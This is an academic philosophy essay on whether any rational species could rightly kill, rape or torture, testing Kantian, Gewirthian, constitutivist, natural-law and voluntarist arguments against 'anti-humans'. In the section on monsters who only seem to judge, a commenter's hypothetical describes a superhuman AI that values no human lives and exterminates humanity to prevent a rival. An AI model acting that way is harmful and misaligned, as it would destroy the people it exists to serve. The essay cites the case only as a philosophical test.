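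Kant might reply that no rational being can will a law that leads to its own destruction. He argued against suicide in a similar way. He thought self-love exists to further life, so a nature in which self-love led people to end their lives would contradict itself. But this argument depends on the purpose of a feeling, which might differ in another species.

The test works better against torture for enjoyment, since very few creatures could will that others inflict severe pain on them. It also works better against rape. A torturer who is sure of remaining the strongest could still propose a narrower law, that the strong may torture the weak. Kant's followers answer that he must be able to will the law from the victim's position as well as his own. If he asks why the victim's position should matter to him, they need a further argument.

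The formula of humanity requires people, whatever their desires, to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Korsgaard, in *Fellow Creatures*, explains that Kant identified our humanity with our rational nature, so the formula would protect a reasoning Martian as well as a human being. Someone who hires a plumber uses him as a means, but not merely as a means, because the plumber has agreed to the work for his own reasons. A man who kills his neighbour for his goats treats the neighbour's life as an obstacle and gives him no say. Rape and torture clearly violate the formula too, but newborns are a harder case because they cannot yet reason.

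The formula condemns even anti-humans who hope to die violently themselves, if they kill victims who have not agreed to it. But the formula assumes that rational nature matters wherever it occurs, and an anti-human can ask why it should accept that assumption.

### How far a law extends

Kant's main argument starts from freedom. In Korsgaard's reconstruction, from her 1992 lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, a creature that reflects can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. When it decides, it has to think of itself as choosing and not as pushed. It cannot choose for no reason, so its will needs a principle. Nothing outside the will can impose this principle, because then the will would not be free. The only remaining requirement is that the principle be a law the will gives itself, which is all the categorical imperative demands.

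Korsgaard accepts this argument but points out that it proves less than Kant needed. Every law is universal, but the argument does not settle what the law must cover. A person who treats each passing desire as a reason follows a law of acting on the desire of the moment. An egoist's law covers the interests of one whole life, and other people's laws cover their family or nation. Only a law that covers all rational beings is the moral law, which requires people to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to follow together.

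This is a major concession from a leading defender of Kant, because it lets an anti-human accept the argument up to this point without accepting morality. Darwin's worker bee can reflect on her instincts, reject some of them and live by a principle she gives herself. If her principle is to serve the hive, she has a law, and she can kill her brothers without breaking it.

### Gewirth on what every agent needs

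Alan Gewirth tried to reach the moral law from the needs of a single agent. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, restates the argument of his book *Reason and Morality* (1978) in reply to critics. Each agent is supposed to go through it in the first person:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that it is worth achieving.
2. I need freedom and wellbeing to achieve any purpose.
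3. So I must have freedom and wellbeing.
4. So other people ought at least not to interfere with my freedom and wellbeing.
5. So I have a right to freedom and wellbeing.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent with purposes has the same right.

The opening step uses "good" in a non-moral sense, so a burglar can accept it as easily as a nurse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, freedom means controlling one's behaviour by unforced choice, and basic wellbeing includes life, health, physical integrity and mental equilibrium. All three practices attack freedom and basic wellbeing. Gewirth also extends the rights to people who will become agents, which seems to cover newborns. If the argument works, an anti-human who kills for gain denies its victim a right that it must claim for itself.

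The crucial step in Gewirth's argument is from needing something to having a right to it. He defends this step by considering an agent who denies that she has a right to freedom and wellbeing. She would have to accept that other people may take them away, and so that it is permissible for her not to have them. But she has already accepted that she *must* have them, so she contradicts herself.

Suppose a neighbour is hunting an anti-human called Brak to take his goats. Brak must stay alive to do anything else, so he runs. He can also think his neighbour has no reason to let him go, since Brak would hunt the neighbour if he had the chance. "I must stay alive" and "he may kill me" could both be true, because the first is about what Brak needs and the second is about what his neighbour has reason to do.

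The philosopher Martin Golding raised a similar doubt, and Gewirth replied that the "must" and the "may" rest on the same standard, the agent's own needs. But by that standard, "other people ought not to interfere with me" means only that Brak needs them not to interfere. When Brak extends this to everyone, he concludes that each agent needs the others not to interfere, which he can accept and still go on killing. If the "ought" instead means that other people have a reason not to interfere, Brak has not accepted it, and nothing about his own needs commits him to it.

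Golding also suggested that a prudent amoralist might never use words like "ought" and "rights". Gewirth had raised this objection against himself, and he has a good answer to part of it. If the amoralist can save her life only by leaving the house, she will conclude that she ought to leave, so she does need an "ought" about her own conduct. Gewirth adds that she must then think that she ought to be free to leave, and that other people ought not to stop her. But this "ought" is about what other people should do, and Brak has already found a way to refuse it.

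The last steps of Gewirth's argument are stronger. An anti-human that claims rights only because it is a hunter, and denies that herders have any, has to agree that it would lose its rights if it became a herder. But if every agent must claim rights, it would still have to claim them as a herder, so it contradicts itself. It can't base its rights on cleverness either, because the claim rests on having purposes to fulfil, which Gewirth says is not a matter of degree. The same argument would show that the members of a species contradict themselves if they reserve rights for the strongest among them, provided that the strongest had to claim rights in the first place.

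Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded Gewirth's theory in a proof assistant, a program that checks every inference. After minor repairs, they proved that his conclusion follows from the theory. This addresses the worry that the argument contains a logical error, but Brak objects to what Gewirth builds into the idea that a need creates an "ought" for others.

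Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, reports widespread scepticism about Gewirth's claim and therefore defends a more modest one. If the least controversial part of the argument is sound, anyone who believes that human beings are equal in dignity and rights must understand human rights in a way that fits Gewirth's principle. That may persuade many human beings, but an anti-human would deny that human beings are equal in this way.

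Even if every step of Gewirth's argument worked, it would show only that every agent must *think* that all agents have rights. As with Caligula's judgement that he should torture people, it would not follow that the thought was true. Gewirth answers that what a rational agent ought to do just is what that agent is rationally justified in thinking he ought to do. This is a natural reply, but Caligula's defenders can also use it to argue that he ought to torture people.

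### "How would you like it?"

Korsgaard's own argument starts from the way reflective creatures see themselves:

1. A human being can step back from any desire and ask whether it is a reason to act.
2. She answers by asking whether acting on it fits a description under which she values herself, such as "mother" or "psychiatrist". Korsgaard calls such a description a *practical identity*.
3. She could give up some of these identities, but she needs at least one, because without any she would have no reasons and could not act.
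4. She needs one because she is a reflective animal, which is what her humanity consists in here.
5. So if she takes any of her reasons seriously, she must value her own humanity.
6. Other people's humanity is the source of their reasons in the same way.
7. So she must value their humanity too.

An anti-human might follow this argument as far as valuing its own reflective nature. If its practical identity were "raider", it would have reasons to raid. G. A. Cohen, in his commentary on the lectures, made a similar point about a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour.

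Korsgaard sees that consistency doesn't require people who value their own humanity to value everyone's. It forces me to admit that your humanity gives *you* reasons, just as mine gives me reasons, but we could still each have our own reasons and be "eternally at odds". She replies that reasons are not private in this way, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no language that only one person could understand. If I named a private sensation "S", and nothing could count as calling the wrong sensation "S", the word would have no meaning. Korsgaard thinks that reasons resemble meanings, because to have a reason is to be under a rule that one might break. If I can bind myself by a rule, she argues, I must be able to bind someone else in the same way.

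She supports this with everyday examples. If someone tells you to picture a yellow spot, you will probably picture one before you can decide whether to. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will feel that you owe an excuse. When a student and a teacher arrange a meeting, they usually look for a time that suits both, rather than each working out their own advantage and then comparing results. So other people's wishes enter our thinking much as our own do.

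Korsgaard then imagines that you are tormenting a stranger, who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" You realise that you would resent it, not merely dislike it, and would think your tormentor obliged to stop. Your tormentor would have this obligation just because you are a person, and the stranger is a person too. Korsgaard thinks you could avoid concluding that you are obliged to stop only by hearing the stranger's words as mere noise, which you cannot do if you know the language.

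But understanding someone's reason is different from sharing it. A general who intercepts the enemy's orders understands them, but they give him a reason to stop the enemy from carrying them out. Caligula likewise hears his victim's plea as words and knows that somebody is speaking, but he takes the plea as a sign that the torture is working.

Her argument works much better against a tormentor who would resent the same treatment. If Caligula thinks that nobody has any business hurting him, he already believes that one person's suffering can give another person a reason to stop, and he needs to explain why only his suffering counts. To escape this argument, an anti-human has to be more like Brak, who runs from his neighbour without resenting him. Such creatures could fear one another and fight back, but they could not sincerely complain of ill-treatment, even when someone killed their children.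 That makes them much stranger than the clever villains who first come to mind, but it doesn't show that they are impossible.

Korsgaard later reformulated the argument in *Valuing Our Humanity*, claiming that when we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and so worth pursuing, we express the value we place on ourselves. But Brak can say that his goats are good for Brak without treating them as good absolutely.

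In her lectures, Korsgaard extends the argument to creatures that cannot speak. An animal's cries, like a person's words, are not mere noise, she says, and they mean that there is a reason to change its condition. If she is right, an anti-human has a reason not to hurt a newborn, even though the newborn cannot ask the anti-human how it would like to be treated the same way.

She also admits two limits to her argument. First, she argues that alien scientists would share our most general ideas of what is right and good, because they too would have to decide what to believe and do, but they might face somewhat different problems and reach different solutions. Second, valuing humanity does not cancel a person's other identities or always outweigh them. So a raider might have a reason not to kill, from its humanity, and a reason to kill, from being a raider, and the argument so far does not establish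 which is stronger.

### The shmagent

Korsgaard's argument is an example of *constitutivism*, the view that certain norms bind all agents because acting at all requires accepting them. Playing chess also requires accepting a standard for judging moves, because someone who moves the pieces without trying to win or even to avoid losing is hardly playing chess. If agency comes with a standard in the same way, nobody who acts can reject it.

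David Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, grants for the sake of argument that nobody can be an agent without the aim Korsgaard describes. A sceptic can still ask why he should be an agent. He might be content to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without that aim. If he needs a reason to play chess before its rules matter to him, he seems to need a reason to be an agent before the norms of agency matter to him.

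Constitutivists answer that nobody can choose from outside agency whether to be an agent. Someone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, as agents do, and deciding to be a shmagent would itself be an act. A chess player can quit the game, but someone who sits still to avoid acting has chosen to sit still, which is an act.

Enoch doesn't think this settles the matter, since an activity can be inescapable without giving anyone a reason to do it well. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess all day may see no point in winning. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* offers constitutivists a better reply, which is that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if they had no reason to be agents. Similarly, a man who had no good reason to become a father may have a strong reason to feed his child.

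This seems a fair answer to the shmagent, but anti-humans don't need to be shmagents. Brak acts, deliberates and keeps to his plans, and he has no wish to do anything else. He only denies that acting commits him to sparing his neighbours. A constitutivist therefore has to choose how much to build into agency. If agency includes only what Brak obviously does, it is inescapable but doesn't rule out murder. If it also includes concern for other agents, Brak is a shmagent only by definition, and the objector can ask whether shmagents who talk, plan and kill could exist.

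According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, followers of Korsgaard claim that every agent will arrive at the same reasons, even one who starts with values like Caligula's. They hope to show this without assuming that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, but some critics think they can do so only by tacitly assuming such facts.

### Reasons that come from upbringing and the body

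Sharon Street thought that the nature of valuing as such was not enough to rule out Caligula, while Korsgaard thought it was. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, argues that both overlook much of what shapes practical reasoning. He points to "further factors" that lie between the features all reasoners share and the particular things one person values.

One example is a *schema*, a cluster of concepts and habits that people absorb from their society. Someone who has learned to queue sees a row of people as something to wait in, and doesn't seriously consider walking to the front. Walden compares a schema to the grammar of a language, which guides how people speak without determining what they say. His other example is embodiment. A man who wants tea reaches for the cup without first considering every logically possible way of getting it, including moving it by thought, and then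 eliminating those his body rules out.

Walden argues that these factors affect what reasons a person *has*, as well as how they think. Suppose Igor lives in an honour culture and someone insults him. He values his honour, so he seems to have a reason to challenge the person who insulted him to a duel. On Street's rules, this follows only if a challenge is necessary to save his honour. Strictly, it isn't, because Igor might persuade everyone that duelling is foolish or find a clever way to humiliate his enemy. Walden answers that these are not live options for someone with Igor's upbringing. Among the choices he can see, only a challenge would save his honour, so he has a reason to issue one.

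The historian Thomas Kuhn described something similar in science. Many theories are logically consistent with any set of observations, so scientists rely on a shared background, or *paradigm*, that determines which problems to work on and what counts as a solution. Walden thinks that a scientist's reasons depend partly on this background, and that everyone's practical reasons depend on something like it.

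Walden then applies the idea to morality. Following the philosopher Kurt Baier, he takes a society to have a morality, and not just customs, if its members ask certain critical questions about its rules and tend to change the rules in response to the answers. People who grow up in such a society learn to see a wallet as somebody's property, and may never think of taking it. In that case, he says, they have no reason to take it. This account gives more guidance than Kant's formulas, which leave it unclear whether someone who dents a parked car must leave a note, or whether someone may break one man's arm to save fifty lives.

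Walden explains well why a decent person doesn't weigh up the advantages of killing the man next door. But his account works just as well for a society of anti-humans, where the thought that never arises might be that of sparing him. Someone who grew up there would have a reason to kill him, just as Igor has a reason to fight. Igor's duel is not murder as defined here, since his opponent has insulted him, but it shows how an upbringing can make violence the obvious choice. Baier's requirement would help somewhat, because the custom would have to survive criticism, but the critics would have grown up with it too.

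Walden accepts that his view doesn't give everyone the same moral reasons, and that the reasons it gives can vary between communities. He also says that a person whose racism rests on a schema, and not merely on something he values, can't get rid of it just by changing his mind, but has to retrain himself and perhaps change the society that taught him. An anti-human who began to doubt the custom of killing would have to do the same.

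### What an Aristotelian can borrow

An Aristotelian has much to gain from the arguments of Kant, Gewirth and Korsgaard, though Woodcock would call an Aristotelian who relied on them a Kantian. If one of these arguments works, humans can tell a murderous Martian that it is making a mistake by a standard that applies to Martians. Foot's theory does not allow them to say this.

The two traditions disagree, but their arguments could also be combined. Kant kept duty apart from happiness and thought that a good person could be miserable, so he did not try to show that murder is bad *for* the murderer. On Aristotle's account, a rational animal lives well by reasoning well, so if murder is a failure of reason, the murderer lives worse for it. If Kant's followers could show that killing for gain is bad reasoning, and Aristotle's followers could show that bad reasoning is bad for a rational creature,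 together they would have an argument against the anti-humans.

An Aristotelian who adopted such an argument would have to depart from Aristotle in two ways. Aristotle thought that what is practically wise differs from one kind of creature to another, and the Aristotelian would have to deny this about justice. Aristotle also thought that students of ethics need good habits before arguments can help them. Good habits would matter less if an argument could show that any agent who rejects morality is inconsistent, however badly brought up.

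Michael Thompson objects that Kant breaks with the concept *human* by starting from a rational being in general. Deligiorgi (2019), in *Moral Natural Norms*, defends Kant's starting point. In her view, he chose it because of a question ordinary people face, not because he found human nature too messy. People distinguish what suits them from what is right, and when doing right means giving something up, they begin to wonder what authority it has over them. Facts about how human beings live don't answer that question, just as the fact that wolves need to hunt together doesn't tell McDowell's wolf why it should join in.

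Deligiorgi also observes that Kant began by looking for something good "without limitation", which he found in the good will. Peter Geach's claim that "good" needs a noun to set its standard counts against this search. But an Aristotelian can borrow from Korsgaard without giving up Geach's claim, because "agent" is also a noun that can set a standard. Korsgaard uses Aristotle's idea of form to explain good maxims. A house has the form of a house if its walls and roof together keep out the weather, and a maxim has a good form if its act and purpose fit together so that one can will it as a law. For example, I may keep a weapon because it is mine, and I may refuse to return yours because you have gone mad and may hurt someone, but not because I want it.

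An Aristotelian who borrows such an argument makes a larger concession about natural ends. If reason condemns murder whatever a creature's nature directs it towards, then its nature no longer determines everything that is good for it, and the examples of the dog and the oak lose much of their importance for ethics. She might limit this concession by grounding only a few prohibitions in reason as such, including those on the three practices, and basing matters like friendship and the care of children on the human life form. But she could no longer claim, as Foot did, that condemning a murderer is the same sort of judgement as calling an oak's roots weak.

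## What could make a murderous rational nature impossible

If an argument like Kant's or Korsgaard's worked, it would show that anti-humans are impossible and explain why. A defender without such an argument can still insist that they are impossible, and Pruss begins with that reply in his 2015 post on natural law ethics. Natural law ethics holds that the right thing to do is whatever accords with one's nature. Someone might ask what would follow if something nasty accorded with a creature's nature, and the natural law theorist can answer that no rational being could have such a nature.

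Pruss accepts that a murderous rational nature is impossible but wants to know why. Many nasty natures seem easy to describe. One species might kill its neighbours for their goats, another might kill them for applause, and another might torture only its cousins. If each of these were impossible for no reason, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that the impossible natures were exactly the ones we find horrible. Pruss thinks this should bother even people who accept that some facts have no explanation. Square triangles and square pentagons raise no such puzzle, because a single fact, that a square has four sides, rules out both.

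Relativists think some of these natures are possible, so they have no coincidence to explain. The puzzle therefore counts against anyone who says that these natures are all impossible without explaining why.

### Sharing in the goodness of God

Pruss's own explanation draws on the medieval idea of *participation*, on which God is good in himself and everything else is good by sharing in a limited way in what God is. A nature is one way of participating in God. An oak, for example, might resemble God only in being alive, and a human also in knowing and loving. No rational creature's nature could require cruelty, because God's nature contains no cruelty to share in. Perhaps nothing explains why God is like that, but Pruss thinks one unexplained necessity is much less troubling than a long list of them.

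In *Natural Law and the problem of contradictory moral norms* (2019), Pruss offers two explanations of why a murderous rational nature is impossible. One is that natures are ways of participating in God, and the other is that creating a creature with such a nature would be contrary to God's goodness. If God would never create anti-humans, and God exists necessarily and is necessarily good, then no possible world contains any, and the rational-animal claim is true. But the murderous nature could still be a coherent design that God refuses to use, and killing would be good for anything with that nature. The relativist would then be right about what makes things good, and mistaken only about which creatures could exist. If natures are ways of participating in God, the murderous nature is not even a coherent design.

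In another post, *Natural Law and the epistemology of permissions* (2019), Pruss proposed that actions characteristic of a kind of being are permissible for it in normal circumstances. A commenter, Walter Van den Acker, replied that he could conceive of a kind of being for which torturing innocent children was characteristic. Pruss answered that such a being may be impossible even though its description contains no apparent contradiction. Theists already have to say this about a universe full of morally perfect people who all suffer horribly for ever. He called it a burden that a theory can bear if it has other advantages. Van den Acker answered that God's goodness might well exclude the suffering of the perfect, but that it excludes the torturers only if it makes torture wrong for every kind of being, and not just for humans. That seems right, and whether torture is wrong for every kind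 of being is the point in dispute.

Lions are a concrete example of the same difficulty. If every nature is a way of participating in God, then so is a lion's, and male lions kill cubs. Pruss makes his claim only about rational beings, so he needs to explain why a lion's way of sharing in God can include killing the young of its own kind but a rational being's cannot. A believer could reasonably say that rational creatures share in God's love and lions do not, but the argument then depends on a particular belief about God's love for persons, and the general idea of participation adds little.

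Theists also disagree about what God could make. Feser leaves room for creatures for which torture would be good, and Gel reads Aquinas similarly. Aquinas wrote that moving upwards is a good act for fire, which rises by nature, and a bad one for earth. Gel infers that if fire and earth could reason, moving upwards might be a duty for fire and forbidden to earth. Madden (2006), in *The Flourishing Life and the Good Life*, instead follows the medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus. He thinks that God is free to set the ends of human life, except the ultimate end of union with God, and that a person can choose justice over what fits human nature. On such a view, an anti-human might have to refrain from killing even if killing fit its nature.

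Pruss also uses the impossibility as evidence for God. In the 2019 post he says he is collecting ways in which natural law, and Aristotelian metaphysics in general, requires theism. In *Book in Progress* (2019) he announces a book arguing that an Aristotelian after Darwin must be a theist to be intellectually satisfied. Arguing from a fact to its best explanation is legitimate, but he then needs grounds other than God's existence for believing that anti-humans are impossible.

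### The Form of the Good

Pruss sees one way to have a similar explanation without God. Plato held that good things are good because they share in a perfect and changeless goodness, the Form of the Good. If natures are ways of sharing in that Form, perhaps no nature could require murder.

Pruss warns that the sharing would have to be much more substantial than most modern Platonists have in mind. They usually mean only that a thing has a property, as a ripe tomato has redness, and sharing in that sense doesn't prevent a creature from having murderous properties.

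An Aristotelian would find this explanation awkward to adopt, because Aristotle rejected the Form of the Good in book I of the *Ethics*. He argued that "good" has as many senses as "is", and that it is hard to see how knowing the Form would help a weaver or a carpenter. The explanation also needs the Form to exclude murder. Anti-humans could be brave, loyal to their friends and good at astronomy, and these look like ways of sharing in the Good. To know that their killing was not another way, we would already have to know that murder is good for nobody. A theist is slightly better off, because many theists believe on separate grounds that God is loving.

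### Monsters who only seem to judge

Angra, one of Pruss's commenters in 2015, tested his view with two examples. One was an artificial intelligence that is far better than humans at language and mathematics, places no value on human lives, and exterminates us so that we cannot build a rival. The other was an alien species that had evolved very different values, like Yudkowsky's "Space Cannibals". Angra saw no reason to deny that either was rational.

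Pruss replied that a rational being is one that characteristically responds to reasons, and that a radically different way of evaluating probably would not produce reasons. A robot vacuum cleaner circles back when its sensor registers a lot of dirt, but it does not value clean floors. Someone who collects thumbtacks does value them, and Pruss thinks this is partly because human valuing normally aims at things that really have value, even if people sometimes end up valuing odd things. If so, a species whose evaluations aimed at nothing of real value would not value anything, even if it was intelligent.

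Gel suggests something close to this for Aristotelians who do not believe in God. Reason detects the value of things, and every rational creature has a special value, *dignity*, so murdering, raping or torturing one is always a grave failure of reason. A rational mother bee would still feel the urge to kill her fertile daughter, but she would come to see it as left over from a time before bees could reason, and learn to control it. This single account would explain why all these natures are impossible. Gel admits that naturalists would still find it hard to explain how evolution produced creatures with both dignity and a faculty for detecting it, except by an astronomically unlikely coincidence. That coincidence is uncomfortably like the one Pruss wanted to explain away.

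In a further reply, Pruss adapts the philosophers' "zombie", an imagined being that behaves as we do but is not conscious. His *teleological zombies* behave like living things but have no natural ends, so nothing counts as flourishing or defect in them. He thinks the physical facts about a creature probably do not settle whether it has natural ends. God might have to supply them, or special laws of nature might produce them only in some arrangements of matter. A species could then fly spaceships and kill for gain without having any natural ends for the killing to fulfil.

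He also describes *ethics-zombies*, which seem to make moral judgements but do not, and compares them with imaginary *set-zombies*. These speak something like English and have a word that sounds like "set", but they deny that sets with the same members are identical, and one of their axioms is that no "set" has exactly three members. Plausibly, they are not talking about sets. If a species' rules for using the word "good" differed this much from ours, its members might not be talking about goodness.

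Angra argued that a theist who defends natural law in this way must say that if there are aliens anywhere in the universe with science and something like a moral language, they either largely agree with us, and would agree more after reflection, or are zombies. Pruss said this was about right, though he doubted that there were any zombies. Angra thought this was a lot to claim about alien life without evidence from biology. Angra also thought the aliens could be making true judgements about something other than what our moral judgements are about. If their eyes responded to other wavelengths, their colour words would follow different rules from ours, but nobody would say that they only seemed to see colours. And if a species could feel guilt and outrage and yet be wrong in all its moral judgements, how can we be sure that we are not that species?

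Pruss replied that the aliens might not feel guilt at all. He imagined a species with exactly our brains but with eyes sensitive to infrared, and pointed out that it is hard to say whether its members would experience our colours. Aliens with different brains are even less likely to share our feelings. This answers only part of Angra's worry, because creatures that blamed one another without our feelings might still think they were making moral judgements, and we might agree.

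The zombie reply is also compatible with creatures that talk, plan and kill one another for goats, and rules out only that the killing would be good for them. On the Aristotelian account, killing cubs serves a lion's natural ends. If the descendants of lions learned to reason and went on killing cubs, the reply implies that they would have lost those ends, or acquired different ones, just because they could now think. God might bring that about, but it is hard to see why it would happen naturally. The comparison with sets is about what words mean. Even if the aliens' word "good" does not mean what ours does, we can still ask, in our own language, whether killing is good for them.

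### Norms with near neighbours

Some differences between rational species don't trouble most people. Frogs leave their eggs and never return, and as Gel observes, rational frogs would presumably do the same without remorse. A defender can accept this if only some norms have to be the same for every rational being. In *Two kinds of norms* (2022), Pruss distinguishes *structural* norms, which belong to the structure of rationality and apply to every possible rational being, from *nature-relative* norms, which depend on a being's particular nature. He thinks monogamy is a nature-relative norm for humans, since other rational animals might naturally reproduce in other ways. His example of a structural norm is Aquinas's first precept of natural law, that good is to be pursued and evil avoided.

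Pruss suggests that we have evidence that a norm is nature-relative if there are other possible norms very similar to it, or if it is vague exactly which norm holds. For instance, people should favour their parents over strangers. If there is an exact degree to which they should, a slightly different degree would make an equally good rule for some other species. If there isn't, it is vague which of many similar rules we are under. The first precept has no such close alternatives. A rule to pursue every good except aesthetic goods would look arbitrary beside it.

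The test changed Pruss's mind about a case much closer to murder. It is wrong to push a large man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people further down the track. Pruss imagines the man in thicker and thicker clothing, until the push has only one chance in a trillion of hurting him and is no longer wrong. Somewhere in between, pushing becomes permissible, either at an exact point, which could have been slightly different, or at a vague one. Pruss used to think that the norms in such cases bind every rational being. He now thinks there could be rational beings for whom it is not wrong to push the man even when he is almost certain to die.

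The three practices have neighbours too, even when we describe them neutrally:

- **Torture.** Inflicting pain on a helpless person for enjoyment ranges from a pinch to agony, with no obvious point at which a cruel joke becomes torture.
- **Murder.** The prohibition covers members of one's community, and a community might include everyone within a day's walk, or only the village, or only the household.
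- **Rape.** The prohibition singles out sex from other kinds of touching that people resist, and another species might care as much about its antennae.

By Pruss's test, then, the exact prohibitions that bind human beings are probably relative to our nature.

Even if another species could have moral rules slightly different from ours, it doesn't follow that it could have opposite ones. It is vague how few hairs make a man bald, but a man with no hair is bald wherever we draw the line. Similarly, Pruss's test finds only rules close to ours, and all of those forbid causing agony for fun. But small differences can add up, as they do in the trolley case. If one species may count slightly fewer beings as part of its community than we do, the test doesn't rule out another whose members each count only a single mate. Almost any killing would then be permissible for them.

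A simpler norm might do better, such as "another's agony is not in itself a reason to cause it". Adding an exception for Tuesdays or for cousins would make the norm look as arbitrary as a rule about aesthetic goods, so by Pruss's test it is plausibly structural. If it is, a species that tortured for enjoyment would always be making a mistake. The norm would not show that a species that killed for goats was mistaken, since its members want the goats and not the agony.

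Aquinas's precept, the norm that Pruss is most confident about, does not rule out a murderous rational nature. It requires every rational being to pursue what is good, so if killing is good for anti-humans, it requires them to kill. The traditional theory leaves room for this. A commenter on Richard's blog post *Contingency in Natural Law Theory* (2006) explains that natural law theorists usually treat first principles as strictly necessary and let secondary ones, such as those about private property, depend partly on circumstances. Given the circumstances, the secondary principles are also necessary. A prohibition on killing for gain could similarly be necessary for any creature with a human nature and absent for a creature without one.

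### Wrong by the very concept

Some philosophers look for the impossibility in the concept of wrongness. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, list moral claims that they take to be conceptual truths, such as that it is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for recreation, to torture others just because they have inconvenienced you, or to rape a child solely to indulge your lust. They mean that these things are wrong *pro tanto*: there is always a reason against them, though a stronger consideration might in principle outweigh it.

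On their account, concepts are abstract ways of thinking about things, not ideas in anybody's head, and each has an essence. Part of the essence of the concept *wrong* is that it applies to anything that falls under *recreational slaughter of a fellow person*. Someone who denied a few of these truths would be to that extent an incompetent moral thinker, and someone who denied many would not be thinking about morality at all. This resembles Pruss's set-zombies, but it requires no claim about souls or natural ends.

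The theory is hard to apply to anti-humans, because Cuneo and Shafer-Landau limit it to "beings like us, in worlds similar to our own". Beings like us are mortal, feel pain, can form friendships and have some degree of empathy and sympathy. Many anti-humans would not meet the last condition. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau added the limit out of caution. They imagine a world in which people regenerate soon after being killed, and allow that killing might not be wrong there. They doubt that recreational slaughter could ever be innocent, but are not sure.

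Critics dispute the claim that the moral fixed points are conceptual truths. Error theorists think that all moral claims are false, so they deny the fixed points, and the theory implies that they do not fully grasp moral concepts. Evers and Streumer (2016) argue in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* that error theorists do fully grasp them. In *The Moral Fixed Points*, a reply to the original paper, Ingram sympathises with the belief in non-natural moral truths but is sceptical about this way of developing it.

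If the fixed points are conceptual truths that cover every rational being, then anti-humans act wrongly, but nothing follows about what is good *for* them. They could agree that killing is wrong in our sense and say that they live by a different system. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau call such a rival system "schmorality" and leave the question of why anyone should prefer morality for another occasion. Swinburne (2024) faces the same question in *How to Define 'Moral Realism'*, where he requires by definition that a moral system include almost all of certain fixed points. That definition can settle whether we call the anti-humans' code a morality, but not whether they have reason to give it up.

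### Laws that might have been different

Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen think that moral laws may be necessary in a way of their own. Fine concludes, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*, that necessity has three distinct sources: the identity of things, the natural order and the normative order. It is a law of nature that nothing travels faster than light, but many philosophers think that the laws of nature could have been different. Rosen argues in *The Modal Status of Moral Principles* that some moral laws are likewise necessary in one sense but metaphysically contingent. In *Scanlon's modal metaphysics* (2017) he says that T. M. Scanlon, who believes in basic principles about reasons, ought to agree. *What Is Normative Necessity?* gives Rosen's definition, that a claim is normatively necessary if it would have been true whatever the non-normative facts had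 been.

If it is a law of this kind that killing for gain is bad for any rational animal, then it would be bad even for a rational species that had evolved to live by it, because how a species evolved is a non-normative fact. The law can be written N∀x(Rx → Bx), where N means "it is normatively necessary that", Rx means "x is a rational animal" and Bx means "killing for gain is bad for x". Such a law would answer William Lane Craig's worry about running evolution again, since no change in our biology or history could make murder good.

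But someone who holds this view gives up more than the relativist does. If the moral laws are metaphysically contingent, there are possible worlds with different ones, and in some of them killing for gain might be good for human beings exactly like us. The human claim, □∀x(Hx → Bx), would then be false along with the rational-animal claim. The definition also doesn't settle what the laws are. "Every creature does well by living according to its nature" could be normatively necessary too, and it implies that murder is good for a creature with a murderous nature.

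Richard had put the main objection to contingent moral laws in 2006. If there could be a world just like ours in every other respect in which nobody had any rights, we could have no evidence that we do not live in it. He thought that a moral difference has to reflect some other difference in the world. Väyrynen (2021), in *Against Moral Contingentism*, makes a related argument about authority:

1. Suppose that in our world some ways of saving lives are wrong, such as pushing a man in front of a trolley, and that in another world the right act is always the one that produces most happiness. The two worlds are otherwise the same.
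2. Väyrynen has an exact counterpart in the other world, called Wayne. Väyrynen must not push the man, and Wayne must.
3. A norm can be real without having any authority over someone's life. A club may have a rule against wearing trainers, and someone can reasonably ask why he should care.
4. Something must therefore explain why one norm has authority over Väyrynen and the other over Wayne. Their circumstances cannot explain it, because they are the same. The content of the norms cannot explain it either, because the arguments for and against pushing the man are equally good in both worlds.
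5. All that is left is that the two men live in different worlds, which matters no more than whether a killing takes place on a Tuesday or a Thursday. Their duties look like the result of a lottery.

Anandi Hattiangadi, whom Väyrynen quotes, replies that nobody worries about this when the laws of nature are contingent. Väyrynen answers that nobody has to decide whether to follow a law of nature. This seems a good answer, but it is not a problem for the Aristotelian relativist, because a human being and an anti-human also have different natures. A difference in nature is at least the sort of thing that might explain a difference in norms.

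### Cruelty for aliens

Laura Callahan defends *theological voluntarism*, on which something even more changeable, God's will, settles the moral facts. Critics ask whether cruelty would have been good if God had willed it. In *Could God Love Cruelty?*, Callahan (2021) first replies that "cruel" already implies "bad", so God could no more make cruelty good than make the number 3 a colour. She recognises that this is too quick, because God might have willed the same acts under a neutral description. Defining murder as wrongful killing fails against the anti-humans for the same reason. In her example, moral agents have reason to cut off infants' limbs at birth to make their bodies closer to oval.

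Callahan's serious answer is a condition she calls Suitability. Moral facts must be suited to the kinds of agents they apply to, so at least some members of each kind must be able to see the point of its morality and respond to it. Human beings could not have a duty to make more things blue, because even the best of us could never make sense of it. A callous individual has no excuse under this condition, because he belongs to a kind whose members can appreciate kindness. A society of slaveholders or cannibals has no excuse either, because its members value honour and love their children, and with time and better company they could learn that they were wrong.

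Callahan argues that no human being could correctly see the goodness of trimming babies into ovals, so what we call cruelty could not have been good for humans. She allows that it might have been good for alien agents who could appreciate its goodness. Like Foot's followers, she accepts the human claim but not the rational-animal claim, though she bases this on what a kind of agent can appreciate rather than on its natural ends. Her condition would not rule out anti-humans, provided some of them could see what was good about the killing.

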